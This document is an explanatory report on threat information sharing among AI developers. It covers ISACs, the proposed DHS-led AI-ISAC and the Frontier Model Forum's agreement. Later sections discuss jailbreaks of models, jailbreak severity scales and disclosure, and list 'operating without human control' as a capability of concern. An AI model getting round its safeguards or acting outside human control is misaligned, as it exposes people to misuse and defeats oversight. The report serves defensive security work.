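# The Proposed AI-ISAC and Threat Sharing Among Frontier AI Developers

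## How companies share threat information, and why states target AI developers

In threat information sharing, organizations that face the same attackers tell one another what they have seen. For example, a bank that finds a malicious program on its network sends the program's fingerprint to other banks, which then check their own networks for it. American companies in several industries have run standing bodies for this purpose since the late 1990s. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, adopted this practice late. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, signed a voluntary agreement to share threat information. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Both arrangements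 use vocabulary from the older bodies.

### One indicator, from detection to defense

Companies mostly exchange threat indicators, which are technical signs that an attack is coming, is under way or has succeeded. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives as examples the internet address of a server that attackers control, the fingerprint (or hash) of a malicious file, and the subject line of a malicious email. It distinguishes indicators from accounts of how an attacker behaves, such as a preference for one kind of malware or a usual order of steps. Those accounts take longer to write, but attackers can replace a server more easily than they can change their habits.

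The handbook describes an invented case in which hackers working for a state spend several months emailing malicious attachments to companies in a single industry. An employee opens one, and it installs malware that contacts a server the hackers run, downloads more tools from it and sends the company's data out. Suppose the security team at one company notices a machine connecting to an unfamiliar address and traces the traffic back to the email. The team now has an indicator, the address of the hackers' server.

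The log that contains the address also holds details the company would rather keep private, such as which internal machine made the connection, perhaps which employee was using it, and which security products the company runs. An analyst removes these before the company shares the log. Johnson and colleagues advise companies to share the attacker's addresses and mask the target's, to cut recorded network traffic down to the packets that concern the incident, and to delete personal information unrelated to the threat. An analyst who replaces an address with a made-up one has to use the same substitute every time, so that the recipient can still tell which machines communicated with each other. Companies take this care partly to protect privacy and partly because a log may show what they can detect. An attacker who learns that can change methods or move on to a weaker target.

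The analyst then adds context (when the team saw the address, how it found it, and how long the indicator is likely to stay valid) and decides how widely the information may be shared. Most of the security world uses the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, whose current version dates from August 2022, defines four labels, one with a stricter variant. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security, explains what the labels mean for a sharing body and its members.

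| Label | Whom a recipient may pass it to | What a sharing body may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody | Nothing; it stays with the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | Pass it to members only with the source's permission |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Its management may pass it to members |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Pass it to members and others in that community |
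| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

If the source of a GREEN message does not specify a community, recipients may assume it means the whole cyber defense community, so a developer that means only the other developers has to say so. Under AMBER, a member that receives a message from the management of its sharing body may not forward it to other members itself. CISA states that the labels have no legal force. Any legal obligation usually comes from a confidentiality agreement that the recipient signed on joining.

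Suppose the analyst marks the address AMBER and sends it to the industry's sharing body, whose staff forward it. Someone at a second company checks that the indicator is correct and relevant, loads it into the firewall, and searches old logs for earlier connections to the same server. If both sides use a standard data format, software can load the indicator automatically. If the search finds no earlier connections, the second company has blocked an attack before it arrived. Sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase Johnson and colleagues repeat from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. In their invented case, the company that shares also benefits. Another member with strong malware analysts studies a sample it posted, identifies more of the hackers' infrastructure and posts the findings. The case shows how sharing should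 work when every participant does its part, but it is not evidence that participants usually do.

### ISACs and ISAOs

When companies share threat information through a central body, that body is typically an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member organization, usually for one industry, that collects, analyzes and circulates it. Infrastructure owners set up these centers, typically as non-profits, and most run a 24-hour warning service, according to the National Council of ISACs, through which the centers coordinate. ISACs are in the private sector and their members govern them, as the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* explains. Most cover physical threats as well as digital ones.

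Members pay for most of this through dues. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a company generally joins by applying, signing a confidentiality agreement and choosing a membership level, which may range from a basic intelligence feed to full participation with better tools. Some sharing groups admit a newcomer only if an existing member vouches for it. Public money has been the exception. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC for state and local governments and election offices, described it as the only ISAC that received annual funding from Congress. An ISAC's own analysts do part of the work, and security staff whom each member assigns to deal with the ISAC do the rest. The members' staff cost the ISAC nothing, but each company has to release skilled people for the work.

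ISACs go back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), which President Clinton signed on May 22, 1998. It ordered federal agencies to protect the systems on which the economy depends, most of which private companies owned. An annex told officials to "strongly encourage" those owners to create a single center for the whole private sector, which would gather, analyze, sanitize and distribute information about vulnerabilities and intrusions. Industry was to decide the center's design and its relation to the government, and the center was to have no regulatory or law enforcement role. The directive named the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model. It also commissioned studies of the liability that companies might incur by sharing information, of legal obstacles, and of the protection of trade secrets.

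Each industry formed its own center, beginning in 1999. In telecommunications, an existing coordinating center took on the role in early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security. Nineteen information technology companies formed the fourth center in January 2001. Congress was already working on legislation to make companies more comfortable with sharing, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001). That February, the Congressional Research Service (2001) listed the private sector's "ability and willingness" to share information with the government among the open questions about PDD-63. Still, the centers spread, and their national council, formed in 2003, had 28 member organizations in August 2026. It had admitted a body for schools on July 30 of that year.

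The AI-ISAC would reverse one feature of the 1998 design, since the Action Plan puts a government department in the lead.

An ISAC assumes an industry with recognizable borders. In February 2015, President Obama promoted a looser form, the information sharing and analysis organization, or ISAO. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015), an ISAO may form around a sector, a region "or any other affinity", including a single emerging threat. It may draw members from business, government or both, and it may make a profit. The order took its definition of an ISAO from a 2002 law and added a policy of encouraging such groups, a plan for voluntary common standards, and a route by which their members could become eligible for security clearances. The White House said at the time that existing ISACs could count as ISAOs and that even a single company could be one. A handful of AI developers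 with a shared worry can therefore organize without first settling whether AI is an industry of its own or which government department should be responsible for it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI security often conflate, based on what triggers them and where the information goes. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and it runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority of a specific event that meets a defined threshold, generally because a law or an order requires it to. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often with help from outside lawyers and forensic specialists.

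A single break-in can call for response, reporting and sharing. If a developer discovers an intruder on the computers that store its models, its engineers cut off the intruder's access and check what was taken. Its lawyers notify the authority named in the law by the deadline, and its analysts send the address of the intruder's server to other developers. If the developer had only spotted and deleted a suspicious email, it might have nothing to respond to and no duty to report, but the sender's address could still be worth sharing. The Forum makes the same point about near misses and early warning signs in general, which it thinks should be shared through voluntary channels.

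The Frontier Model Forum also warns against mixing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting, because companies will limit what they tell a sharing group if taking part can trigger a duty to report. The Forum has an interest here, since the companies that fund it would have to report, and it disclaimed any involvement in mandatory reporting in slides presented at a NIST workshop (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also offers some support for the concern. It examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies to account, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. The study leaves out security incidents, so it applies only by analogy, though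 the incentive looks much the same.

In practice, reporting to an authority and sharing intelligence with other companies can overlap. In a hypothetical case from the NIST handbook, a government team learns from several sources that a foreign group is attacking aviation companies. The team warns the targets, receives new indicators from them, removes the names and sends the results to other firms. No rule requires any of these exchanges. A company deciding whether to share information cares most about what the recipient may do with it.

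### What a state attacker may want

A state attacker, meaning a hacking group that a government runs, pays or directs, has at least four things to gain from a frontier developer. Attempts to gain them leave quite different traces, so how much a shared indicator could reveal also varies.

The most valuable target is probably the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or ban their account. A thief who breaks in over the network needs phishing emails, malware and servers to receive the files, and each of these can yield an ordinary threat indicator. If the same group uses the same servers against a second developer, a warning from the first could stop the theft. An employee who copies the files may leave nothing that another company could look for.

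Training methods are harder to protect this way. They include the code, data preparation and the many small decisions that make a large training run succeed. If a spy steals documents about them over a network, the same indicators apply. But much of this knowledge is also in people's heads, and a government can get it by recruiting a researcher or by listening to conversations, which a firewall can't detect.

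A state, or a company it supports, may instead want the model's outputs. In adversarial distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against the terms of service. The rival can do this without a break-in by opening many accounts and asking questions, and any one request can look like ordinary use. The evidence is in patterns, such as accounts that share payment details or internet routes, or prompts that follow one template. These patterns are useful to share because a rival that draws on one developer's model has reason to draw on others. However, they are sensitive because they concern customers, and a pattern that identifies the rival may also match a legitimate business that uses the model heavily.

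Finally, state hackers may want to use a developer's model to attack somebody else, for example by having it write malicious code or search a target's network for weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported state-linked groups doing this. The developer's records of account behavior can help another developer recognize the same users when they switch to its service after a ban. The addresses and file fingerprints from the same case would be most useful to the targets, which may be hospitals or power companies. A group made up only of AI developers would not reach these targets, because they would look to a different ISAC for warnings.

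How much this helps also depends on how capable the attacker is. The most widely used scale for AI developers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough effort behind one operation |
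|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

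The levels describe operations, and one government can work at several of them. Its hackers may send cheap phishing emails to every AI company in the country while a separate team spends two years preparing to enter one of them. An indicator is worth sharing only if another company will encounter it. Sharing therefore works better against the phishing emails, because the hackers reuse servers and files across targets. A team with an OC5 budget can afford to build tools that it uses against only one target.

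## The AI-ISAC in the US AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies. One of these, a single sentence long, is to establish an AI-ISAC (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead the effort, with help from two other offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The AI-ISAC is meant to encourage the exchange of threat information and intelligence on AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors." The White House set no deadline or budget for it and did not specify who could join.

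### Whom the center would serve

"Critical infrastructure" is the government's term for industries the country depends on, such as banking, energy and emergency services. AI development is not one of the official sectors. Read literally, the sentence concerns power companies and banks more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

The AI-ISAC's place in the plan supports that reading. It comes under the heading "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", after a paragraph that gives two reasons for concern. The first is that AI is becoming a better tool for hackers, while many infrastructure owners have little money for defense. The second is that when those owners adopt AI, attackers can target it, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. The White House dealt with the security of AI developers in an earlier part of the plan, on innovation, where it asked the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI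 and the intelligence agencies to help leading American developers protect their work against hackers and insiders. That recommendation does not mention an ISAC.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described the AI-ISAC in February 2026 as a center "for the AI industry". It expected the center to help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators. The plan's wording allows this interpretation, but what the center could do would depend largely on who its members were.

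| Members | What they could share | What the center would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked through AI, such as utilities, banks and hospitals | Phishing campaigns, malware, flaws in the AI tools they use | Developers' records of the accounts behind an attack |
| Companies that build AI | Attempts to steal model weights, signs of adversarial distillation, details of banned accounts | A direct way to warn the targets of an attack |
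| Both | All of the above | Probably some candor on the developers' side |

Suppose a state group uses a developer's model to write malware for attacks on water utilities. If only utilities and other operators belong to the center, the first utility to find the malware can warn the rest, but no member knows anything about the account that produced it. If only developers belong, the company that bans the account can warn its competitors, but the utilities get no warning before the malware reaches them. A center with both kinds of member could connect the malware to the account early. But the operators are also the developers' customers, and a company may not want to describe a flaw in its model to customers who are deciding whether to renew a contract. A closed group for developers inside the larger center might reduce this problem. In Cybersecurity Dive's version, the government passes information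 between the two groups, so developers don't have to disclose flaws directly to customers, but every warning takes an extra step.

### What "led by" a department would change

Many of the plan's recommendations begin with "Led by" and the name of an agency, which assigns the task to that agency. In the AI-ISAC sentence, the phrase comes after the center's name, so it is ambiguous. DHS might lead the setup of the center and then hand it over to its members, or it might lead the center permanently. In an early report on the plan, Cybersecurity Dive assumed that DHS would "create and run" the center.

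Members govern an ordinary ISAC, so they can decide whom to admit and what to pass to the government. If DHS ran the AI-ISAC, it could make those decisions itself and would hold the information from the start. This matters to companies because DHS also has regulatory duties, and its agency CISA has been preparing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, the AI-ISAC would handle both incident reports and threat intelligence, which is close to the mixture the Frontier Model Forum warns against.

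A department can also change the terms on which companies take part. In mid-2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils in which infrastructure owners exchange information with officials and advise DHS. It replaced a 2006 framework whose liability protections had let executives discuss incidents together without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. The new charter omits those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, argued that the government had to address the legal exposure that keeps companies from talking. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported that ANCHOR-CI's authorization runs for two years unless the DHS secretary extends it. An AI-ISAC could have a different charter,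 but if DHS wrote it, members would depend on the department in the same way.

CISA coordinates a Communications ISAC for the telecommunications industry. In May 2026, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other companies launched a second center, the non-profit C2 ISAC. Its first board consists of the eight founders' security chiefs, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*. The C2 ISAC builds on the government's center, and its executive director used to work at CISA and the FBI, but the companies still wanted a body of their own. AI developers might also set up their own center if DHS ran the AI-ISAC.

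### Funding, classified information and overlap

Membership affects who could pay for the center. Dues would suit frontier developers, several of which are among the richest companies in the world, much better than infrastructure operators. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June that AI-enabled attacks were a particular danger to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. These operators are the least able to afford another membership, so a center meant for them would need federal money or subsidies from richer members. Federal money would make admission easier, but the center would then depend on Congress's budget decisions.

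The plan calls for sharing "intelligence" as well as information. Some of what the government knows about state attackers is classified, and companies need staff with security clearances to receive it. DHS has its own intelligence office and could put cleared staff in the center. The plan's sentence on the AI-ISAC lists no other intelligence agency as a partner, although the recommendation on protecting developers does involve the intelligence agencies. If the center admitted both a cleared developer and a small water utility with no cleared staff, its analysts would have to write two versions of many warnings, and members would get different amounts of help.

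The AI-ISAC could also duplicate existing work. Two recommendations below it, the White House told agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies using existing sharing mechanisms. Several bodies already had some role in this work or have since taken one on. CISA (2025) had published a voluntary process that January for sharing AI threat information through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and the Forum's members had signed their agreement in March.

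The private sector has also started sharing information across industries. The company-run Alliance for Critical Infrastructure had nearly 50 members in communications, energy, finance, information technology, transportation and water. In November 2026 it added chief executives from six more sectors, according to the group's announcement in Business News This Week, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. The alliance exchanges information with ISACs and has published guidance on AI-driven threats. It could not replace an ISAC because it focuses more on shared weaknesses and good practice than on indicators. But it does some of what the phrase "across sectors" seems to require.

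### Status in December 2026

As far as public records show, the AI-ISAC does not exist as of early December 2026. DHS has not announced an opening date, director or members.

The last substantial update came on February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, spoke at a technology industry summit in Washington. He described an "ongoing policy dialogue" among officials and companies. He told reporters afterward that a "pre-decisional memo", an unapproved draft containing a couple of options, was moving through the government, and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov reported him as saying that the right balance between government and industry leadership mattered most. Officials were therefore still discussing the extent of DHS's role six months after the plan put it in the lead.

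Andersen said they were taking care not to build something too similar to what companies already had. They also wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel a need to form "a separate, parallel group" later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The telecommunications companies launched their own group three months after he said this.

By July, other projects had moved ahead of the AI-ISAC. A copy of CyberScoop's page of AI-ISAC coverage from that month still had nothing newer than Andersen's February remarks. CISA had launched ANCHOR-CI, whose design Andersen had discussed the same day as those remarks, and the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems find. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that a presidential order in June had assigned the clearinghouse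 work to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, but not to DHS.

On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. On November 12, the task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.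 Such standards could cover part of what an AI-ISAC would do.

Members of Congress have tried to expand CISA's work on AI by other means. On October 8, two House Democrats reintroduced a bill to create an AI security task force inside the agency, which would review federal efforts and advise outsiders on risks, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. In November, House Republicans introduced four bills. Three concern AI agents on federal networks, investigations of major cyber incidents, and the hiring of AI experts. The fourth, the SECURE IT Act, would write into law DHS's existing role as lead agency for the information technology sector. Based on the descriptions in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, none of them would create an AI-ISAC. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized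 cyber-threat sharing law* reported that the 2015 law protecting companies when they share cyber-threat indicators was due to lapse on December 11.

Andersen's memo may still be circulating, since agencies do not usually publish such drafts. But the administration has given much of the related work to other departments, and a DHS-led center looks less likely than it did in July 2025.

### A new center or the existing ones

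One argument for a dedicated center is that a developer may see someone using its systems to prepare an attack before any victim does, while a sector's ISAC mainly sees attacks on that sector. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, cited an AI-enabled attack that Anthropic had detected through its own monitoring as evidence that AI companies and the government need to share information. A developer with such a warning might have to reach operators in a dozen industries. A center that covered all of them would give it one place to send the warning, and could employ analysts who understand attacks on models, whom few utilities can afford. Andersen also wanted to use the government's "leadership position" while the field was young. His agency would gain authority from a new center under DHS, but it might have had trouble staffing one because it was trying to replace staff it had lost.

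The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, asked the government to work through existing ISACs instead. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, along with phishing and custom malware, and that nobody has proposed an ISAC for either of those. An ISAC is useful because its analysts look at every threat to a sector and tell members which to deal with first, and a separate center for AI would divide that overview. A hospital's security team has to block a malicious email in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The IT-ISAC added that if the government has intelligence on AI-driven threats, it can already share it through existing channels for sensitive material. The IT-ISAC has forums for AI threats, and the National Council of ISACs passes information between sectors.

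The IT-ISAC's opposition is unsurprising, since a new center could compete with it for members, money and officials' attention. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that use AI against ordinary companies, but weaker for attacks on AI developers. A bank has no use for a list of accounts that are copying a model through its outputs, and a developer would be reluctant to share that list where many other technology companies could read it. The IT-ISAC also argued mainly about intelligence the government already has, while much of what an AI-ISAC could add would come from developers.

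Meserole also favored existing channels, but he mainly meant the voluntary arrangements that many developers have with CAISI and other parts of the government, and the Forum's own sharing agreement. He presented these as complements to the ISACs. He told the subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch." He thought the government could help more by clarifying what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to an agency. He also wanted channels to focus on information that recipients can act on, so that important warnings do not get lost in the volume.

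His point about speed has some support. The Forum's members had signed their agreement before the Action Plan appeared, while DHS still had no center ten months after the plan. Gold Eagle is a counterexample, since the White House announced it only a month or so after ordering it. The AI-ISAC's delay may therefore have less to do with newness than with disagreement over who should run it. Trust is also a limited foundation, because the Forum had only six members when Meserole testified (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and other developers would need an invitation or another channel. He said that he would not advocate specific policies, and the Forum has a rule against lobbying. But the Forum, which its members fund, runs one of the channels he wanted policymakers to strengthen.

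The IT-ISAC and Meserole are both partly right, because they are talking about different information. The IT-ISAC and its counterparts can warn companies targeted by attackers who use AI, and the Forum can warn its members about thefts and misuse of models. But neither the IT-ISAC nor Meserole explained how a warning would get from a developer to a water utility. Gold Eagle may pass on warnings about software vulnerabilities, but those are different from information about an attacker's addresses, files and habits. The Forum could agree to send the National Council of ISACs a stream of indicators with customers' details removed. That would cost far less than a new center and would not need a department to lead it. If the developers won't agree to it, or the ISACs can't use what they receive, the argument for a dedicated center becomes much stronger.

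### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for cyberthreats (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the group's report, argued that AI already resembles the 16 existing sectors because many public and private services rely on a small number of models and one attack could spread across several industries. Maksimov preferred CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross from one to another.

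Designation would bring companies benefits, many of them free, including help with incident response, security software and threat intelligence for the sector. It would also clarify the structure of an AI-ISAC, with the sector's companies as its natural members and CISA as their counterpart in government. ISACs in other industries generally work this way and are run by their members, so DHS could lead the sector without running the center. Even after designation, companies would have to form an ISAC and pay for it, or persuade the government to do so.

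This center would differ from the one in the Action Plan. Its members would mainly be companies that build and run AI, while banks and hospitals would stay in their own ISACs and still need a link to it. The proposed sector is also broad, covering model weights, evaluation systems, data centers, chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. A chip factory and a model developer face some different attacks, and some of these companies already belong to other sectors. But an ISAC with data centers among its members would have reason to cover physical threats too. Johnson noted that Iranian drones had attacked data centers owned by Amazon.

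Matt Hayden, a former DHS assistant secretary, expected at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but he was less sure that they would get their own sector. He told Johnson that the information technology or telecommunications sector could absorb them, and the space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests. He also predicted a turf war over any formal lead for AI security. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for a larger federal role in AI, and designation would be a step toward one, though the group would not run the new sector. CISA would gain the most from designation. If Congress passed the SECURE IT Act and the government placed frontier models in the information technology sector, CISA would have much of the lead role without a new designation, and the IT-ISAC would have a strong claim to be the developers' information-sharing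 center.

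## How the Frontier Model Forum agreement works

Six companies were already exchanging information while officials were deciding who should run an AI-ISAC. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the Frontier Model Forum's only members, and Meserole told Congress that all of them are party to its voluntary "side agreement". The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and set up legal protections. It announced the agreement on March 28, 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

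During that year the Forum also tried a simpler form of sharing, arranging for researchers at the other companies to hear about work that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing. Anthropic's research covered several jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, and OpenAI's reports covered misuse of its models. Both companies intended to publish this information anyway, whereas the agreement lets members exchange material they would rather keep private.

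### Three categories of information

The information members share must fit one of three categories. One is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include a newly found jailbreak and evidence that someone has corrupted a model's training data.

Another category is threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. For example, if hackers try to reach the computers that store a company's model weights, the company could share the address of the hackers' server.

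The last category, capabilities of concern, covers things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control. For example, one company might tell the others that its newest model can complete a stage of a cyberattack that earlier models always failed. The others could then test their own models for the same ability. An ordinary ISAC has little use for this category because members such as banks rarely find that their own products have become dangerous.

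These definitions cover some of a state attacker's aims better than others. An attempt to steal model weights is clearly a threat. State hackers' use of a model to attack a hospital may not be, because the Forum defines threats as attacks on models. If the hackers used a jailbreak, the developer could share that as a vulnerability. But if their requests looked like ordinary programming, they may not have bypassed any safeguards, and the published definitions don't make clear whether the developer could share details of their accounts. The theft of training code is another borderline case. The agreement itself may be more precise than the Forum's summaries.

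### What recipients may do with the information

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine uses to which a recipient may put shared information.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for instance by generating artificial examples that address a known gap |
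| Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and help others evaluate models independently |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behavior, unauthorized access and possible misuse |
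| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Recipients may use the information only for the listed purposes. The Traffic Light Protocol's labels, by contrast, limit who may see a message but not what they do with it. Forum members need limits on use because they compete with one another.

Without limits on use, members could exploit shared information commercially. If one member disclosed that an unreleased model had become much better at finding software flaws, its rivals would learn something about its next product and could bring forward a launch or redirect their own research. A sales team could run jailbreaks shared by a rival against both companies' models and advertise the results. Details of suspicious accounts might reveal who a rival's customers are. A company that expected any of this would share only information that its rivals couldn't use against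 it. Antitrust law is another reason for the companies to keep commercial uses out.

Safety and commercial uses are hard to separate, though. Six of the nine entries limit recipients to using the information for safety and security, with words such as "solely" or "only". But a company that fixes a jailbreak also has a product that appeals more to cautious customers. The entry on safety research is the loosest, since it extends to independent evaluations of what models can do. Compliance is also hard to check, because an engineer who has read about a rival's model can't forget it when she moves to a product team. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the information within their safety and security staff. The Forum says the agreement brings together the teams that work directly on these risks, but it has not said who checks how they use what they receive or what happens to a member that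 breaks the rules.

The nine uses do not include warning anyone outside the group. If one member tells another that hackers are preparing to attack water utilities, the list does not clearly allow the second member to tell the utilities. The member that discovered the hackers could still warn them, because the limits apply to recipients. Unless the full agreement has a separate rule for such cases, the warning depends on that one company.

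### From a jailbreak at one company to a safeguard at another

The Forum has never published a step-by-step example of one member sharing information with another. Its statements and individual companies' disclosures support some parts of the following sequence better than others.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Testers at the first company find a jailbreak, or an outsider reports one | Inferred for the Forum; some companies describe their own reporting routes |
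| Triage | The company judges how serious it is and whether it fits the agreement | Inferred |
| Preparation | Staff remove customers' details and trade secrets | Inferred from the Forum's statement that its system protects intellectual property |
| Transfer | The jailbreak goes to other members through a confidential channel | Documented by the Forum, without details |
| Testing | The second company tries it on its own models | Documented as a permitted use; inferred as a practice |
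| Changed safeguard | The second company retrains its model or adjusts a filter | The Forum reports improvements but no specific case |
| Feedback | The second company tells the first what it found | Inferred |

Triage is the step that has changed the most since the agreement began. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that resembles CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easily someone can use it. A common scale would help a company that receives many jailbreaks at once decide which to test first. But the proposal came more than a year and a half after the agreement, so members must have sorted their earlier exchanges in some other way.

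Anthropic had already published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It wrote the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a program that gives trusted defenders access to advanced AI tools. The draft has counterparts to the Forum's three criteria and adds a fourth, how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The total score sets one of five levels, from informational to critical. The company may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

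The first criterion compares the jailbreak with tools that attackers already have, so the same behavior can receive different ratings. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been rated serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to find it today rates zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A recipient also can't simply copy the sender's rating, because a jailbreak that is critical in one company's strongest model may unlock very little in another company's weaker one, or may not work there at all.

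The second company therefore has to test the jailbreak itself. If it works, the company can use it to generate training examples that teach the model to refuse, or it can adjust a classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Either change can have downsides. Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model, for example, deliberately block some harmless requests to catch more dangerous ones, and blocking more harmless requests frustrates more legitimate users. Two companies could reasonably make different changes in response to the same jailbreak, and nothing the Forum has published requires them to make any.

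A jailbreak that an outsider reports to one company may never reach another. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave described OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, but even with those contacts he had uneven results when reporting jailbreaks. Developers listened, but they disputed how serious a finding was, set their own timetables for fixing it and did not guarantee that they would act. The Forum's channel could save an outside researcher from persuading six companies separately, but only if the company that received the report chose to pass it on.

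### Reported results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026 reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer.

The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from someone with good or bad intentions. A request to look for weaknesses in a piece of software, for example, might come from its owner or from a hacker. The resources cover biological and cyber risks, and include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond and datasets for testing the models. They may prove to be among the agreement's more useful products, because every developer has to decide which of these requests to answer, and a company acting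 alone may worry about losing customers if it is stricter than its rivals.

By May the Forum was making a stronger claim, that information shared in the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms," but it didn't describe any of the improvements.

The claim is plausible, since a collection of jailbreaks is easy to turn into a set of tests. But the Forum's own funders take part in the program it was reporting on, and the members might have found many of the same flaws without the program, since they all test their models and researchers publish jailbreaks openly. Stronger evidence would be a flaw that one company reported and another fixed before anyone exploited it. The Forum may know of such cases and could describe one without naming the companies or the technique.

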